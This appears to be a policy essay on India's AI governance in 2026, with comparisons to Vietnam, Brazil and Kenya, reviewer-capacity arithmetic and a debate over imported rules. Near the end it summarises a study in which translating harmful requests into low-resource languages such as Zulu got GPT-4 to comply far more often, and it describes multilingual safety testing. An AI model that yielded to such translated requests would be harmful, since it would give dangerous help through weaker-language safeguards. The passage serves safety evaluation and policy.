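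In an official statement in December, the Press Information Bureau (2025) stressed that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That is true only where a regulator has a law to apply. The central bank supervises banks, but a company selling recruitment software has no equally obvious supervisor.

### India's institutions, and who sits on them

The committee recommended a small, permanent group to coordinate AI policy, with sector regulators among its members. The government set one up in April 2026 but left the regulators out. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, lists the central bank, the telecoms and securities regulators and the Data Protection Board among those missing. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, whose tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

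An expert committee that includes academics and three industry associations advises AIGEG. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the committee's role as purely advisory. The committee still gives industry a regular way to brief the group, while the regulators who are supposed to enforce the group's policies have no seat. The government could easily fix this by adding them.

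India also has an AI safety institute, which the government announced in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and companies take on projects for a small centre. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), in one round the government chose five projects on subjects such as checking systems for bias, from more than 400 proposals. By July 2026 the wider programme was supporting 13 projects.

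The design makes good use of scattered experts, but a collection of research projects can't easily examine a new model in the week it comes out. Under the guidelines, the institute would test systems and draft standards, and regulators would handle enforcement. The guidelines don't propose giving the institute the power to demand access to a model. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, defines such institutes as bodies that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. India's network does more research on measuring risk than testing of models.

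### What changed in 2026

The IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said in December 2025 that he was inclined "to avoid putting in a new law", according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. But by July he was saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its main subject. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds that he still expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The ministry had still not published the paper by 6 December and attributed the delay to developments in advanced models,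 Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported. A few weeks' delay is reasonable if it keeps the paper from being out of date when published, but advanced models will keep developing, so the ministry could give the same reason for delay every month.

Other bodies did not wait to issue guidance. The telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on 30 October (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). On the same day, an industry body published advice on how businesses, AI developers and service providers should divide liability (Business Standard, 2026, *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises*). The national cyber incident team, CERT-In, then issued guidelines for AI security audits with four tiers of risk.

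| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video, 20 February | IT ministry | Binding, but only on intermediaries |
| Coordinating group, April | IT ministry | None over companies |
| Telecoms guidelines, 30 October | Telecoms regulator | A draft |
| Liability guide, 30 October | Industry body | None |
| Security audit guidelines, November | CERT-In | Unclear |
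| Consultation paper on a law | IT ministry | Not yet published on 6 December |

The labelling rules are India's first binding duties written specifically for AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The audit guidelines don't exempt small firms in the upper tiers, but Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that they don't state their legal basis, a start date or the consequences of ignoring them. Without these details, start-ups can't tell whether they have to pay for an audit, and careless companies can assume they don't.

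Courts have meanwhile been testing how far existing law applies. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely linked a minister to wrongdoing. The judges also asked why people had to go to court to get plainly abusive material removed, as Nadkarni's August column in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* recounts. Most people, unlike a minister or a film star, can't hire lawyers, so a few successful cases show that the law covers the harm but not that it protects the public.

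Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, raises a different objection. He argues that most of India's rules on AI come from one ministry without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easy to issue and to reverse. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after the industry complained. The quick reversal did some good because the rule was a bad one, but the ministry could drop a good rule just as quickly.

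He also complains that the rules are aimed at companies and leave out the state. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because a state government's computer system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system cut off thousands of families, who then had to prove that they were poor, and no law required an official to review their cases.

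### Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Suppliers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, so much of the law is too new to judge. Self-classification saves the ministry a lot of work, but if a supplier classifies a dangerous product as low risk, the ministry may not notice until the product harms somebody.

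Brazil has been trying to pass a broader law. The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, and India's committee still listed it as a proposal in November 2025. The Senate's text would ban some uses, put duties on high-risk systems, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. The data protection authority would coordinate the existing sector regulators. This is close to India's idea of working through sector regulators, except that the regulators would be part of the system the bill sets up. While the bill was pending, the data protection authority used its existing powers against Meta.

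In March 2025 Kenya launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. It covers infrastructure, data, research and governance, but puts no duties on companies. Kenya's 2019 data protection law has done more to restrain them. In May 2025 the High Court relied on that law to order Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, to delete the eye scans it had collected from Kenyans. A country with few people to draft rules may gain more from funding a data protection office than from writing another strategy.

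| Country | Main AI text | Status | Who can act against a company now |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Guidelines of November 2025 | Voluntary; a law under discussion | Sector regulators and courts, under older laws; the IT ministry on labelling |
| Vietnam | AI law | In force since March 2026, with later deadlines for older systems | The government, under the new law |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Through the Senate in 2024; still a proposal in November 2025 | The data protection authority and other regulators, under older laws |
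| Kenya | National AI strategy | A plan without duties for companies | The data protection office and courts, under the 2019 law |

Vietnam is unusual in the Global South. Pattanaik cites the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries there had only "soft law", meaning guidance that nobody can enforce.

Regional bodies also offer guidance. The African Union's non-binding Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, asks members to write national strategies and set up institutions in 2025 and 2026. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later. The guide is more practical than the African Union's strategy because it includes a risk assessment template, based largely on Singapore's work, that a ministry with no AI staff could give its suppliers immediately.

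### Ten reviewers and forty systems

Even a well-designed law needs enough people to apply it. Suppose a country hires ten reviewers who each work 200 days a year, and its ministries and banks want to introduce 40 AI systems. A full review takes 60 days and includes tests with local data. A light review takes 5 days, mostly spent reading the supplier's documents.

| Plan | Days needed | Days left out of 2,000 |
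|---|---|---|
| 40 full reviews | 2,400 | None: 400 short |
| 10 full and 30 light reviews | 600 + 150 = 750 | 1,250 |
| 23 full and 17 light reviews | 1,380 + 85 = 1,465 | 535 |

The first plan is impossible, so the office would either hold up useful systems or start skipping steps. The second leaves 1,250 days, enough for 25 incident investigations of 50 days each. The third gives more systems a proper test but leaves time for only ten investigations. If three reviewers took jobs in industry, the total would fall to 1,400 days, which is too few for the third plan but would still leave 650 days under the second. A new office is likely to lose people and face surprises, so it should start with something close to the second plan.

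Real demand could be much higher. According to Nadkarni's August account, Indian ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February 2026 summit. Many will not go ahead, but the ten reviewers would need almost 23 years to review them all in full, or nearly two years to give each one only a light review.

It matters which ten of the 40 systems get a full review. Suppose one of the 40 matches names to decide which families keep a food subsidy, like the program in Hyderabad. If it covers 200,000 families and wrongly cuts off 1% of them, 2,000 families lose the subsidy.

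| Rule for choosing full reviews | Likely to get one | Likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | A national tax chatbot | The food program, which covers one state |
| Most computing power used in training | Anything built on a frontier model | The food program, which is simple software |
| Sector | Banks and hospitals | The food program, unless welfare is on the list |
| Worst result of a mistake for one person | The food program | Slightly bad farming advice to millions |

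A light review might include a check of 100 families' records. With an error rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no mistakes (0.99^100). If it contains one, the supplier can call it a fluke. A full review of 1,000 records would find about ten mistakes on average, which are much harder to dismiss.

The fourth rule is the best of these for a small office, because a family that loses its food can't wait for the next review. It still leaves a gap, which the office can narrow by picking three of the 30 lightly reviewed systems at random each year for a full review. That takes 165 extra days. Each system then has a 10% chance of a surprise full review each year, or about 41% over five years, which gives its supplier some reason to fill in the forms honestly.

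Complaints can also move a system up a tier, but some people complain more than others. The ten largest Indian cities have about half of the country's ChatGPT users but less than a tenth of its people, according to Nadkarni's April column. An office that relied on online complaints would hear far more about chatbots in Mumbai than about missing rice in a village. It should also take reports by phone and from ration shops, where staff will often be the first to notice that a family has stopped coming.

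### The dispute over imported rules

Borrowing rules from other countries saves drafting time and eases trade, and both benefits matter more to a country with only ten reviewers. If a small country invents its own tests, a developer may leave the market rather than take them.

Critics reply that imported rules reflect somebody else's priorities. The Hindustan Times opinion piece warns that if India waits while others define AI safety for the developing world, it "will inherit their answers". Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an official of the national AI programme asked for wider consultation on safety rules, and that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India lacked its own benchmarks. An Indian regulator can copy a foreign rule that models must be fair, but without local benchmarks it has no way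 to measure whether a model treats castes differently.

The best data in this dispute show how a model's safety varies by language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into other languages. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English, so it would have looked almost perfectly safe in an English-only test, but it complied with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several languages with little online text, including Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, succeeded with 79%.

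GPT-4 is old, and developers have had three years to fix the problem, so these rates may not apply to current models. A later exercise suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In 2025 government testers from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, Britain and elsewhere put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly published models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards still varied by language and type of harm. The testers also compared an AI grader's judgements with people's and found the grader less reliable in some languages than in others. A country that buys automatic tests therefore still needs speakers of the language to check the results.

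Local harms are a stronger objection to importing rules than language is, since better translation won't fix them. Europeans testing a medical scanner would have no reason to check whether it reveals the sex of a foetus. The Hyderabad program would fall below any compute threshold, so a country that imported only California's law would have no rule about it. The EU's AI Act does treat decisions on public benefits as high-risk, and Pattanaik wants India to borrow that part while holding the state to the same standard as business. Importing the wrong rules is therefore a bigger problem than importing rules at all, and it is easy to do when the rules in the news are mostly about frontier models.

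Priorities are harder to settle with evidence. A government may reasonably decide that getting a decent medical chatbot to villages without doctors matters more than a small risk of misuse, and a limit copied from abroad could block the chatbot. But officials can also use "local priorities" as an excuse to exempt their own systems, and the people those systems harm are often too poor to object. A useful check is to ask who bears the risk of each change to the foreign text. The public loses little if the government drops a form that only big exporters need, but without the right to have an official review a decision, the widow in Hyderabad would have lost her rice.

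Language testing also gives smaller countries something to bargain with. A weak safeguard in Zulu is a danger everywhere, because someone in Texas can use a translation tool to write a request in Zulu. Developers and foreign safety institutes need people who can write realistic tests in Zulu, Telugu or Guarani and judge the answers. A government that trains even five such people could offer their work in exchange for early access to models or the full results of other countries' tests, which it could never afford to run alone.
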